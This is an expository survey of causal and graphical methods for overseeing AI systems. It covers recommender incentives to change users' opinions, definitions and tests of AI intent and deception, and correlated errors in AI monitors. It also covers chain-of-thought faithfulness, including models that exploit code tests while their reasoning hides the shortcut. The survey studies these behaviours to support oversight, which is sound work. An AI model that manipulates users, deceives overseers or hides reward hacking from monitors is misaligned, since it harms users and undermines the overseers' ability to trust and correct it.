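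Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object to assuming that an agent is competent at every goal. They prove that if an agent is not optimal and its choices depend only on the current state and the goal, then for any δ below 1 it does worse than δ allows on some goal, perhaps a very deep one. This is compatible with the 2025 theorem, which sets a maximum depth and allows agents to use their history. It also supports the practical point that real agents know some parts of their environment much better than others.

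Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time, using goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition's probability. An agent can pass for one transition and fail for others. The table compares the largest error each theorem allows for the gripper, with P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1.

| Result | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues, no randomising | 0.048 | 0.015 |
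| Cifuentes, randomising allowed | 0.074 | 0.020 |
| Lu and colleagues, one transition | 0.032 | 0.027 |

The bound from Lu and colleagues is the tightest at 100 tries, but part of it depends only on δ and P, so more tries cannot bring it below about 0.026. Their algorithm takes the true probability as an input and checks whether the agent's choices are consistent with it. An overseer could therefore use it to test whether a system understands a critical step that people already understand, such as submitting a payment, but not to certify that the system knows something people do not.

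All of these procedures require the overseer to give the system carefully designed choices, not just watch it do its ordinary job. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines what an overseer can learn without such choices, and finds that a system's world model and its behaviour in new environments can be only partly inferred from its ordinary behaviour. In the hospital, a system that also sees each patient's sleep record might refer everyone with insomnia whether it models insomnia as a cause of depression or as a symptom, but the two models would lead to different choices in the noisy ward. The paper uses a system's behaviour to derive bounds on its beliefs rather than a single answer.

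### Reading a graph from attention

Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, look for causal structure inside models that predict the next move in Othello or chess, where each move is a token. They analyse the models' recorded attention weights to look for a graph of which moves depend on which. Earlier researchers had found the state of the board in an Othello model's activations and had shown that editing it changed the predicted moves.

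An attention head computes a new vector for each token as a weighted sum of vectors from that token and earlier ones. In matrix form this is Z = AV, where row i of A contains the weights used to compute token i's new vector. Each row of A sums to one, and its entries for later tokens are zero.

A linear causal model has a similar form. If every variable is a weighted sum of its parents plus noise, then X = GX + U, where G contains the strengths of the arrows. Solving for X gives

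X = (I − G)⁻¹U

Each entry of (I − G)⁻¹ is the total effect of one variable's noise on another variable, summed over all directed paths. If the variables are in causal order, this matrix also has zeros for later variables, and it has ones on the diagonal. Dividing each row of A by its diagonal entry gives a matrix of the same form, D⁻¹A, where D contains the diagonal of A. Rohekar and colleagues set the two matrices equal. They also assume that the noise terms are independent and have variance 1, so the covariance of the variables is

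C = (D⁻¹A)(D⁻¹A)ᵀ

where ᵀ means that rows and columns are swapped.

For example, suppose the third token gives 14 percent of its attention to the first token, 29 percent to the second and 57 percent to itself. Dividing each figure by the last gives 0.25, 0.5 and 1. If the second token gives one third of its attention to the first and the rest to itself, the same division gives 0.5 and 1. The covariance between the first and third tokens is then 0.25, but their partial correlation given the second is zero. An independence test therefore deletes the link between them, and the known token order makes the result the chain 1 → 2 → 3. The third token attends directly to the first, but the method attributes the dependence between them to an indirect effect through the second.

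For each game, the method runs such tests on each head of the last layer and returns one partial ancestral graph per head, a type of graph that allows for hidden causes. In one Othello game, a graph had an arrow from the opening move to the third move, which was legal only because the opening move had flipped a particular disc.

To measure how clear the structure is, Rohekar and colleagues divide the p-values of the tests at 0.01 and compute

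R = H_ind − H_dep

H_ind is the entropy, or spread, of the p-values above the threshold, where the test finds independence. H_dep is the entropy of the p-values below it. True independences should give evenly spread p-values and strong dependences should give p-values close to zero, so a clear structure should have a high R.

The models were trained on real games, about 132,000 of Othello and 2.9 million of chess. The main tests used 1,000 sequences of random legal moves for each game. The Othello model's next move was legal 95 percent of the time on average, but only 88 percent after 15 moves. In both games, the models' moves were more often legal when R was high.

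For Othello, the average R was higher before legal moves than before illegal ones at every length tested from 15 to 30 moves, but the difference was statistically significant only from 15 to 22. With only the correlations between pairs of moves, the difference was significant only at 20 moves. The conditional tests therefore added information beyond the pairwise correlations.

### Is the attention graph a world model?

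Setting the two matrices equal is not evidence that the network has learned a causal model. D⁻¹A always has an inverse, so without hidden variables, exactly one G satisfies the equation for any attention matrix, including one from a network with random weights. Only the pattern of independences could be informative. Running the same analysis on random networks, as Méloux and colleagues recommend for other explanations, would show how much of that pattern comes from training.

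The assumptions behind the tests are also doubtful. Rohekar and colleagues appeal to the central limit theorem for the noise, which can explain why a sum of many small influences is roughly Gaussian, but not why the noise terms would be independent or have equal variance. They use the last layer because tokens cannot influence one another after it. But earlier layers have mixed information between tokens, so the vectors that the method treats as independent noise may depend on one another. Because attention weights are never negative, the model cannot represent a negative total effect. The method also assumes faithfulness.

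Even if the graphs were correct, the relation between R and legal moves would still be only a correlation. A confusing position could make the attention pattern less clear and an illegal move more likely, without the unclear pattern causing the illegal move. The researchers also switched off heads according to their scores, and removing high-scoring heads reduced the share of legal moves more than removing low-scoring ones. This shows that high-scoring heads matter more for legal play, but they might matter for another reason, such as having a larger effect on the output.

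An overseer could use R as a warning sign that a model is likely to break the rules, if the correlation also holds outside board games. The graph reveals much less about what effects the model predicts its actions will have. Its arrows connect moves within one game, and it contains no probabilities for what would follow a different move. To learn those probabilities from the network's choices, an overseer would have to give it goals and observe its actions, as in the gripper example. A model that only predicts the next move does not take goals as input, so the 2025 theorem does not apply to it directly.

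## What can a causal diagram show about an AI system's incentives?

A causal diagram can show what an AI system would gain by influencing its surroundings. This is often easier to work out than the system's own causal model, which an overseer has to read out by giving the system carefully designed choices or analysing its activations. An analyst draws the surroundings as a causal graph, marks what the system decides and what its developers score it on, and examines the paths between the two. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) proves which conclusions the arrows alone support.

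### A recommender that can change its users

One of their examples is a system that recommends posts. Its influence diagram has five nodes:

- H₁, the user's original opinions;
- M, the system's model of those opinions;
- P, the posts it shows, which are its decision;
- H₂, the user's opinions after seeing the posts;
- K, the user's clicks, which are its objective.

The arrows are H₁ → M, M → P, H₁ → H₂, P → H₂, P → K and H₂ → K. An arrow into a decision, such as M → P, means that the system can use M when it makes that decision. P has no equation until someone chooses a policy, a rule for picking posts given M. An optimal policy maximizes the expected number of clicks.

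Suppose all users start with moderate opinions. Calm posts leave them moderate, while provocative posts turn half of them extreme. The table gives invented figures for the average clicks per user.

| Opinion after seeing the posts | Calm posts | Provocative posts |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 5 | 4 |
| Extreme | 9 | 8 |

Provocative posts get one click fewer than calm ones, whatever the user's opinion. But extreme users click more on everything, so provocative posts average (4 + 8)/2 = 6 clicks and calm posts 5, and the optimal policy is to show provocative posts.

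### Four questions about each variable

Everitt and colleagues give a graphical test for each of four questions about a variable X.

| Concept | Question | Test on the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Could the system score higher by knowing X before it decides? | With an arrow added from X to the decision, X is not d-separated from the objective given the decision and the other observations |
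| Response incentive | Does every optimal policy respond to changes in X? | A directed path leads from X to the decision |
| Value of control | Could the system score higher if it could also set X? | A directed path leads from X to the objective |
| Instrumental control incentive | Does the decision affect the score by way of X? | A directed path leads from the decision through X to the objective |

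The tests for response incentives and value of control exclude arrows into the decision from observations that have no value of information. The test for value of information applies only to variables that the decision does not affect.

For the recommender, the tests give these results:

| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
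| Original opinions, H₁ | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Model of opinions, M | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Later opinions, H₂ | – | no | yes | yes |
| Clicks, K | – | no | yes | yes |

The original opinions have value of information because they affect clicks through H₂ even when M and P are known. The system could therefore do better by observing the user's real opinions than by relying on its model of them. The response incentive runs along H₁ → M → P, and the designers want this incentive because posts should suit the user's interests. The system would also benefit from controlling the original opinions, but it cannot, since they come before its decision.

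The designers do not want the system to have an instrumental control incentive on H₂. We can measure this incentive in the example by supposing that users see the provocative posts but hold the opinions they would have had after calm ones. Clicks per user then fall from 6 to 4, so the system gains two clicks per user by changing opinions.

No test that uses only the graph can do better than these. If the required path is missing, the incentive cannot exist, whatever the numbers are. A path shows only that an incentive is possible, because some numbers create the incentive and others may not. For example, if extreme users clicked no more than moderate ones, the diagram would be the same but the recommender would gain nothing by changing opinions. The tests also don't measure how strong an incentive is, and they cover only a single decision. To apply them to a series of decisions, an analyst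 has to assume a policy for the later ones.

### Scoring the recommender on predicted clicks

Everitt and colleagues suggest scoring the system on the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. The arrows into the objective are then P → K and M → K, and H₂ no longer has a path to it. Provocative posts now score 4 and calm posts 5, so the optimal policy shows calm posts. The system still has an incentive to raise predicted clicks by choosing posts that suit the user.

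The change also removes the original opinions' value of information, because only the model of them affects the score. If the model is wrong about a user, the system gains nothing by finding out, which the designers may not want.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalise this redesign. They call part of the environment delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. Political opinions are an example, since designers may have no right to decide which opinions a system should reward. A path-specific objective counts only the effects of an action that do not pass through the delicate part. If a is the action under consideration and ā is a default action, the recommender's score is

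score(a) = K(a, H₂(ā))

This means the clicks that a would get if opinions developed as they would under ā. It has the same form as the quantities in activation patching, where one component takes its value from a different run. With calm posts as the default, the scores are again 5 and 4.

Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways to estimate H₂(ā). The most principled is to simulate how opinions would develop under a trusted policy. The designer can also assume a rule for how opinions normally change, or hold opinions at their starting values, as the predicted-clicks design does.

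A small simulated world shows what a path-specific objective does. An agent can walk the long way to an ice cream for a reward of 1, or take a short path for a reward of 10, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary optimal agent pushes the person into the river. An agent with a path-specific objective that treats the person's position as delicate goes the long way. If the person ends up in the river by accident, this agent takes the short path, so it still responds to changes it had no incentive to cause.

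To use this method, the designer must supply the causal graph, choose the default, measure the delicate variables at least partly, and decide, as a moral matter, what counts as delicate. Over more than one step, experiments alone cannot determine the score. Suppose today's posts affect how often a user returns, and frequent visits affect both clicks and opinions. The score then depends on how much the user would click if they visited as often as they would after the actual posts, but their opinions had developed as if they had visited as often as they would after the default posts. No experiment can produce both visit rates in the same user, but a simulation can if its equations are right.

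A path-specific objective also does not prevent side effects. If moderate users clicked 5.5 times on provocative posts, the recommender would show those posts for the clicks alone, and half its users would still become extreme. Farquhar and colleagues found a similar problem in a simulation where users became more interested in whatever topics they saw. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in preferences but did not stop it, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The method is therefore safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues say that stability is hard to prove.

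### Finding the agent by experiment

So far, the analyst has decided which node is a decision and which is an objective. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to learn this from experiments. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

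Their method adds a mechanism node for each variable to represent how that variable depends on its parents. The recommender has a mechanism for posts (its policy), one for opinions (how users react to posts) and one for clicks. The experimenter changes one mechanism while holding the others fixed, lets the system adapt, and checks whether its policy changes.

Suppose the experimenter stops provocative posts from changing users' opinions. After retraining, the recommender switches to calm posts, which now get 5 clicks instead of 4. The experimenter therefore adds an arrow from the opinion mechanism to the policy. To find out whether opinions matter for their own sake, the experimenter also makes clicks independent of opinions. The policy then stops responding to changes in the opinion mechanism, so opinions are only a means to clicks.

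The arrow from the click mechanism to the policy passes a stricter test, because the policy responds to that mechanism even though clicks affect nothing else in the graph, and it would stop responding if posts had no effects. Kenton and colleagues call such an arrow terminal. A variable is a decision if its mechanism receives a terminal arrow, and an objective if its mechanism sends one out. The experimenter has now learned that posts are chosen for the sake of clicks without assuming it at the start.

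This is structure learning from interventions, and it is provably correct under strong assumptions:

- Every agent chooses the best policy after every change, and changes policy only when it has something to gain.
- The experimenter can make each variable depend on its parents in any way at all.
- Only decisions have mechanisms that receive terminal arrows.
- Each separate group of linked decisions and objectives belongs to a single agent, and each agent's decisions lead to its objectives.

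The last assumption fails when a person and an assistant share an objective, and the method then merges them into one agent. It also fails when an action affects the agent's objective only by changing how another agent behaves, and the method then misclassifies the first agent's decision as an ordinary variable.

The result also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If the graph omits clicks, the method labels their parents as objectives, so the recommender would appear to value extreme opinions for their own sake. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that nothing defines what counts as a mechanism. One can write the same causal model with or without mechanism nodes, and the method finds an agent only in the version with them. The paper also calls the method theoretical rather than practical.

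Whether a system is an agent by this definition also depends on what we include in the system. A trained policy with fixed weights is not an agent, because it does not adapt when the world changes, but the policy together with its training process is. Similarly, an existing thermostat would not adapt if its heater started to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently for such a heater.

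Mechanism nodes revealed a gap in the predicted-clicks design. Suppose developers train the click predictor on ordinary records of past users. It learns that users who see provocative posts click 6 times on average, because the records include clicks made after opinions had changed. The recommender then provokes users again, although its diagram has no path from later opinions to predicted clicks. The diagram omits a link between mechanisms, because the way people react to posts has shaped the predictor. Kenton and colleagues conclude that graphical tests for incentives are reliable only if no mechanism other than a policy depends on another mechanism. Everitt and colleagues had already warned that the predictor must not include the effect of earlier posts, and suggested training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if offered individually.

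### Several agents

Influence diagrams can include several agents, each with its own decisions and objectives. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) traces this idea to the multi-agent influence diagrams of Koller and Milch, which later researchers developed into structural causal games. When agents can adapt, the effect of an intervention depends on whether it happens before or after they choose their policies, a distinction Kenton and colleagues take from *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023). Suppose a regulator requires warnings that stop provocative posts from changing opinions. If developers train the recommender after the rule takes effect, it shows calm posts and gets 5 clicks. If they trained it earlier and do not retrain it, it keeps showing provocative posts and gets 4.

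A product may also contain more than one agent. In a common design, a critic predicts the reward of each action and an actor picks the action with the highest prediction. If an analyst treats only the critic as an agent, with accuracy as its objective, the diagram can seem to show that the system has no incentive to influence the world. A diagram that treats the actor and critic as one agent shows the incentive.

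### Intent and deception

An incentive depends on what optimal policies gain, while intent concerns the reasons for a particular choice. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) roughly define an agent as having intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. Suppose half the recommender's users would become extreme whatever it showed them. Calm posts would then get (5 + 9)/2 = 7 clicks, more than the 6 from provocative posts, so the recommender would have no reason to show provocative ones. By this definition, it intended to make users extreme. If provocative posts also made users sleep badly, and bad sleep had no effect on clicks, the recommender would not have intended that.

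Ward and colleagues prove that intent has the same graphical test as an instrumental control incentive. They also give a version of their definition of intent that an observer can apply without knowing the system's objective. The observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system's behaviour changes. The two versions agree if the agent is optimal under every intervention and never changes its behaviour without a gain.

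They tried this test on GPT-4. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model told them to call an ambulance and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on the way, it recommended aspirin. The test therefore counts getting an ambulance to the user as an intended outcome. Another case gave a misleading result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach them. But the added sentence probably also drew attention to what the text was about. An experimenter can rarely change one fact in a language model's prompt without changing something else.

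Definitions of deception use the concept of intent. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) describes a game in which a defender, who is usually strong, always defends its position so that an attacker cannot tell when it is weak. If the attacker were guaranteed not to attack, the defender would choose the honest policy of retreating when weak. The defender therefore intends to prevent the attack by hiding its weakness.

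*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) warns against inferring deception from outputs alone. Suppose one fair coin decides whether a system trades on inside information, and another decides whether it admits to trading. It will trade and conceal it a quarter of the time, although nothing in the system favours lying. A better test is to compare denying a real trade, which protects the profit, with admitting to a trade that never happened, which gains nothing. If a model favours only the profitable falsehood, that is evidence that the benefit of misleading someone affects its answer.

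Shkolnikov ran guessing games and stock-trading scenarios on two families of open models. Some behaviour that looked deceptive arose without the proposed mechanism, but other experiments showed that what the recipient knows can affect how strongly a model prefers a deceptive answer. Even then, the deceptive strategy may come from the prompt or the training data. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that a model's apparent beliefs change easily with context and models often treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. Both make it hard to show that a false statement contradicts what the model believes.

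### What happens if an arrow is wrong?

All these conclusions depend on a diagram that someone has to supply. Suppose an analyst has records from an older recommender. Half of the users saw provocative posts. In a survey at the end of the month, half of those users held extreme opinions, and nobody who saw calm posts did. The records also contain clicks, which match the earlier table. Two diagrams fit:

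- P → H, P → K and H → K. The posts made a quarter of all users extreme.
- H → P, P → K and H → K. A quarter of users were extreme all along, and the old system sent provocative posts to all of them and to a third of the rest.

Here H is the surveyed opinion. The diagrams differ only in the direction of the arrow between posts and opinions. Both link every pair of variables, so by the equivalence theorem no independence in the records can distinguish them. The probabilities also match, because in both diagrams a quarter of users are extreme and saw provocative posts, a quarter are moderate and saw provocative posts, and half are moderate and saw calm posts.

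The first diagram has a path P → H → K, so a recommender trained for clicks may have an incentive to change opinions. In the second, no path leads from posts to opinions, so the recommender has no such incentive. At most it has an incentive to respond to the opinions users already hold. With the figures above, it would show everyone calm posts, which get one more click whatever the user's opinion. An analyst who used the second diagram when the first was correct would approve a system that makes half its users extreme.

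Showing posts at random would settle the direction of this arrow, as would surveying opinions beforehand. Even the random experiment can leave other errors undetected. Everitt and colleagues give a pair of diagrams that produce the same data under every policy but differ in one arrow, and only one of them has an instrumental control incentive. This could happen here if provocative posts made every user extreme. Clicks would be 5 after calm posts and 8 after provocative ones, and the increase could come from the posts themselves or from the change in opinion. The recommender gains by changing opinions only in the second case. To find out which case holds, an experimenter would have to change opinions by some means other than the posts.

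Engineers can often draw part of the diagram with confidence because they built what determines the system's observations and score. Most of the uncertain arrows represent effects on or by people. *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) has language-model agents draw their own influence diagrams before acting and revise them as they go. This lets people check the agents' assumptions, but agents can also draw arrows in the wrong direction.

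### Does a trained system pursue its training objective?

The analysis assumes that the policy is optimal for the objective in the diagram, but training may produce a different policy. Ward and colleagues discuss an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, the agent ignored it and continued to the end. A diagram with the coin as the objective would have predicted the wrong behaviour. Agents trained with coins in many places did go for the coin.

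*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay from December 2025, argues that very different motivations can earn the same reward. A recommender that gets 6 clicks per user might be pursuing its score, or it might have a long-term goal and seek clicks only so that developers keep using it. It might also follow a collection of habits, such as showing provocative posts to anyone who hesitates over one. Recommenders with these different motivations could behave very differently after training.

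The essay also notes that current models are far from optimal for their rewards, partly because training never explores some of the behaviour that would earn more reward. The recommender might never discover that provoking users leads to more clicks later, because provocative posts lose clicks until opinions change. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measured how fully models use their abilities to pursue a given goal, and found that most models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI do not use them fully. Such measurements are difficult because, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes, an agent that fails may lack the ability rather than the goal.

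One reply is that the diagram describes what training rewards, whatever the system's motives. If changing opinions leads to more clicks, training strengthens whatever produced that behaviour, whether a goal or a habit, so an instrumental control incentive is a good reason to worry. Its absence is less reassuring, because a system with a long-term goal of its own, or with habits from earlier training, might change opinions even if scoring the system on predicted clicks stops training from rewarding this.

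Researchers can also test the trained system, as they did by moving the coin. The essay suggests offering a model high reward for clearly harmful behaviour, to distinguish between two explanations that fit the same training record. A model that pursues reward should accept, while one whose main goal is for developers to keep using it should refuse, to avoid revealing itself.

A diagram of the training objective may also become better or worse at predicting behaviour as models change. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misaligned behaviour of current models as still somewhat incoherent, but increasingly like an effort to do well in training and evaluations. If that continues, such diagrams should predict behaviour better. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the 2025 essay, gives a reason to doubt this. It says that the original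 model left out how an AI's motivations change when the AI reflects on them, and that this process might turn out to be the main cause of those motivations.

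## How can graphical models help to supervise an AI system?

A diagram of incentives helps most before anyone deploys a system. Once the system is running, an overseer has to judge particular actions from imperfect evidence, such as alarms from monitors and the system's own written reasoning. A graph can show how these sources depend on one another, and so how strong the combined evidence is.

### When do two alarms count as two?

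Suppose 1 percent of a system's actions are misconduct. Two monitors each raise an alarm for 90 percent of misconduct and for 5 percent of harmless actions. (These numbers are invented.) After one alarm, the probability of misconduct is

0.01 · 0.9 / (0.01 · 0.9 + 0.99 · 0.05) = 0.15

Let M stand for misconduct and A and B for the two alarms. If the monitors err independently, the graph is A ← M → B, and two alarms give

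0.01 · 0.9² / (0.01 · 0.9² + 0.99 · 0.05²) = 0.77

If the second monitor only copies the first, the graph is M → A → B. The second alarm then adds no information, and the probability stays at 0.15.

Most pairs of monitors probably fall somewhere between these extremes. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) models the errors of several language models with a hidden factor U that they all share:

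Zⱼ = √ρ · U + √(1 − ρ) · ξⱼ

Model j errs when Zⱼ falls below a threshold. U and the model's own noise ξⱼ are independent Gaussians with variance 1, and ρ sets how much of the noise the models share. For monitors, U might reflect how much a harmless action looks like a dangerous one. The middle row of the table applies these assumptions to the example, with ρ = 0.5 for both false alarms and misses.

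| How the monitors err | Double alarms in 10,000 harmless actions | Probability of misconduct after two alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 25 | 0.77 |
| With a shared factor, ρ = 0.5 | about 122 | 0.41 |
| The second copies the first | 500 | 0.15 |

The middle column suggests a test. An overseer can run both monitors on actions known to be harmless and count the double alarms. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) measures the dependence between two AI judges by how often both give a particular verdict on cases with the same true label, minus the product of their separate rates. For false alarms, this is

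P(A and B | harmless) − P(A | harmless) · P(B | harmless)

It is zero if the false alarms are independent, about 0.01 in the middle row, and 0.0475 if one monitor copies the other. The overseer also needs to repeat the test on cases of misconduct, and may have to stage some if real ones are rare.

The test requires knowing which actions were harmless. In the independent case, each monitor flags 5.85 percent of all actions, and both flag 1.06 percent. Correlated false alarms could produce the same figures even if there were no misconduct. The overseer therefore cannot tell from unlabelled alarms, however many there are, whether the monitors err independently.

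Independence is a poor default assumption for monitors built from language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Models shared wrong answers substantially more often if they were individually accurate, or if they had the same developer or base architecture. A somewhat weaker monitor from another developer may therefore add more information than a second strong one from the same developer.

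A low average correlation between judges' errors can still mislead an overseer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compares AI judges' errors after deployment with their errors on a clean calibration set. When the judges fail together on all kinds of case, the correlation rises and the overseer can detect the problem. But when they fail together only on a vulnerable subgroup of cases, the average correlation falls, even though the majority is wrong more often. An overseer who watches only the average would then trust the judges more when they had become less reliable. Estimating dependence separately for different kinds of case, such as different languages or tasks, would be safer.

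### Does the answer depend on the written reasoning?

Many language models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. Overseers read this text for signs of misconduct, and this check is most useful if the text helps produce the answer. Let Q be the question, W the written reasoning and A the answer. In the ideal case, the graph is the chain Q → W → A. If the question determines the answer directly and the reasoning does not affect it, the graph is the fork W ← Q → A.

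Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, set out three requirements for reasoning that an overseer can rely on:

- It is sufficient if little uncertainty about the answer remains once W is known.
- It is complete if Q provides almost no further information about the answer once W is known.
- It is necessary if changing W changes the answer.

A model that follows a hint in the question without mentioning the hint fails the second requirement. Testing the third requires an experiment, because reasoning can predict an answer perfectly without causing it.

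Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran early experiments of this kind in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* They corrupted the reasoning while keeping the question fixed, for example by replacing its numbers with random ones. They also changed the instructions while keeping the reasoning fixed, for example by adding a user's wrong guess. If a change significantly altered accuracy, they drew an arrow from the part they had changed to the answer. Only 4 of 24 combinations of model and task had the ideal chain, in which the instructions affect the answer only through the reasoning. With GPT-3.5, corrupted reasoning cut accuracy on word problems from 74 to 2 percent, but on addition only from 78 to 76 percent. GPT-3.5 could evidently add the numbers without relying on its written steps.

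A follow-up, *Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025), found the ideal chain in 30 percent of cases for ordinary language models and 63 percent for reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, both trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, each had it on five of six tasks. Models trained to imitate another model's reasoning had it on only half.

DeepSeek-R1 writes a long passage of thinking and then a shorter solution. Fu and colleagues corrupted each separately. The table gives the model's accuracy in percent.

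| Task | Unchanged | Thinking corrupted | Solution steps corrupted | Wrong guess added to the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 99.6 | 99.4 | 27.8 | 97.8 |
| Multiplication | 99.0 | 98.8 | 65.2 | 98.2 |
| Competition mathematics | 96.2 | 95.6 | 85.8 | 96.0 |

Fu and colleagues held the solution steps fixed when they corrupted the thinking, which blocked any effect that passes through those steps. The experiment therefore shows that the thinking has little direct effect on the answer, but it doesn't rule out an indirect effect.

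The classification also doesn't reflect the size of the effects. Fu and colleagues count addition as a failure of the ideal chain because the wrong guess lowered accuracy by a statistically significant 1.8 points, although the solution steps had a far larger effect. Some results also changed between the two studies. GPT-4 had the ideal chain for word problems in the first study, but neither intervention had a significant effect in the second.

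### Why an unchanged answer is hard to interpret

A model may correct an error in its own reasoning. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, altered the reasoning of nine open models and let them continue. The alterations included false facts, wrong steps and paragraphs from Wikipedia. Most models nearly always reached the right answer anyway, often after writing something like "Wait". But the alterations still affected what the models did. The Wikipedia paragraphs, for instance, lengthened the reasoning by 53 to 665 percent on average, depending on the model. As with self-repair inside a network, a small effect on the final answer does not show that the altered part was unimportant.

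An experimenter can prevent this recovery by making the model answer immediately. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked the model for an answer. They studied only cases where reasoning had made the model much more confident. Confidence typically jumped at a single sentence and then stayed high. The jump came after 13 to 23 percent of the reasoning in Gemma 4 26B, depending on the task, and after 43 to 68 percent in gpt-oss-20b.

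Scalena and colleagues then altered 20 percent of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on hard mathematics problems. When they altered the part up to the jump, 61 percent of answers stayed the same, compared with 95 percent when they altered the part after it. They conclude that the later reasoning has little or no influence. The comparison is biased toward that conclusion, because the model could still read the intact early part when the later part was altered, but had no intact copy when the early part was altered. Altering half the numbers in the later part changed 28 percent of answers, so the model does not ignore that part entirely. An overseer should still be cautious about treating late reasoning that looks like double-checking as evidence that the model was undecided.

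Treating the whole text as one node can also hide which parts of it affect the answer. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) tested four Qwen3 models on document-based questions they had answered correctly. Replacing the answer stated in the reasoning with a wrong one made 40 to 64 percent of final answers wrong, although the models could still see the documents. Deleting the step closest to the supporting evidence made only 5 to 16 percent wrong. The final answer therefore depended much more on the conclusion written in the reasoning than on that step, a difference that a single arrow from W to A would not show.

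*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) tested the effect of replacing one reasoning step with text from another problem. When the step was of a type that had already looked unnecessary, accuracy changed by only 0.2 percentage points, which is consistent with no effect. Replacing other steps lowered accuracy by about 2 points more, so most single steps mattered little. The exception was a logical deduction test whose steps depend closely on one another, where replacing the supposedly unnecessary step lowered accuracy by 8.8 points.

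Several of these studies include only questions that the model had answered correctly. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, show how this choice can change a result. They changed one value in an arithmetic problem and checked whether the model gave the correct new answer. GLM-5.3 did so for 50.7 percent of all problems, but for 58.1 percent of those it had originally answered correctly. If F is 1 when the model adapts correctly and K is 1 when its original answer was right, the gap is exactly

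Cov(F, K) / P(K = 1)

One likely reason is that easier problems improve both scores. The number of operations that could be changed in the problem accounted for 43 percent of the gap, and the rest is unexplained. Pan and Pan edited the problem rather than the model's reasoning, so their percentages do not measure the arrow from W to A. The same selection can also bias studies that do measure that arrow.

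An overseer also can't assume that the result for one behaviour holds for another. QwQ-32B mostly had the ideal chain on mathematics and logic, yet in the earlier experiment on refusals, its written remarks about being tested explained little of the change. So the test has to cover the kind of misconduct the overseer hopes to detect.

### Training the answer to use the reasoning

Developers can also try to strengthen the path through the reasoning. Jia and colleagues trained small models on arithmetic questions with a hint that was right 75 percent of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the models learned to follow the hint but rarely mentioned it. They mentioned it much more often under the most consistent alternative, in which only the positions of the reasoning text contribute directly to the weight updates.

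In another experiment, models had to repair computer code but could earn full reward by storing the answers to the visible tests. Models learned this shortcut under both kinds of training. Their reasoning almost never revealed it under ordinary training but often did under the alternative, so a monitor could catch the shortcut even though training had not prevented it.

Measuring such improvements is difficult. Jia and colleagues compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. One acknowledged the hint 89 percent of the time and the other 54 percent. A measure based on hiding the reasoning from the model ranked the models in the wrong order, while measures based on gradients ranked them correctly. The researchers therefore relied mainly on gradients, which estimate the effect of small changes and may miss the effect of replacing a whole argument.

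### Putting a graph between the model and the decision

Designers could use a language model only to read the evidence and have a Bayesian network make the decision, instead of testing whether the language model uses its reasoning. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) proposes such a system and illustrates it with an application for unemployment benefits. Experts draw a network in which employment, income, residency and contribution record affect eligibility, and employment also affects income. A language model reads the applicant's file and proposes a value for each condition.

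In Leonelli's hypothetical case, the model is confident that the applicant is unemployed but also finds weak signs of regular income. The network flags the conflict and asks the model to look again at the evidence on income, such as bank statements. After the second reading, the record shows these probabilities:

| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| Unemployed | 0.91 |
| No regular income | 0.83 |
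| Resident | 0.97 |
| Sufficient contributions | 0.88 |
| Eligible | 0.87 |

An applicant could dispute one entry, and an auditor could check the calculation. For example, if the law required all four conditions, eligibility could not be more probable than the least probable condition, at 0.83. The network puts eligibility at 0.87, which implies that it counts some applicants as eligible without meeting every condition. The auditor could ask whether the law allows that. A paragraph from a language model would be harder to check in this way.

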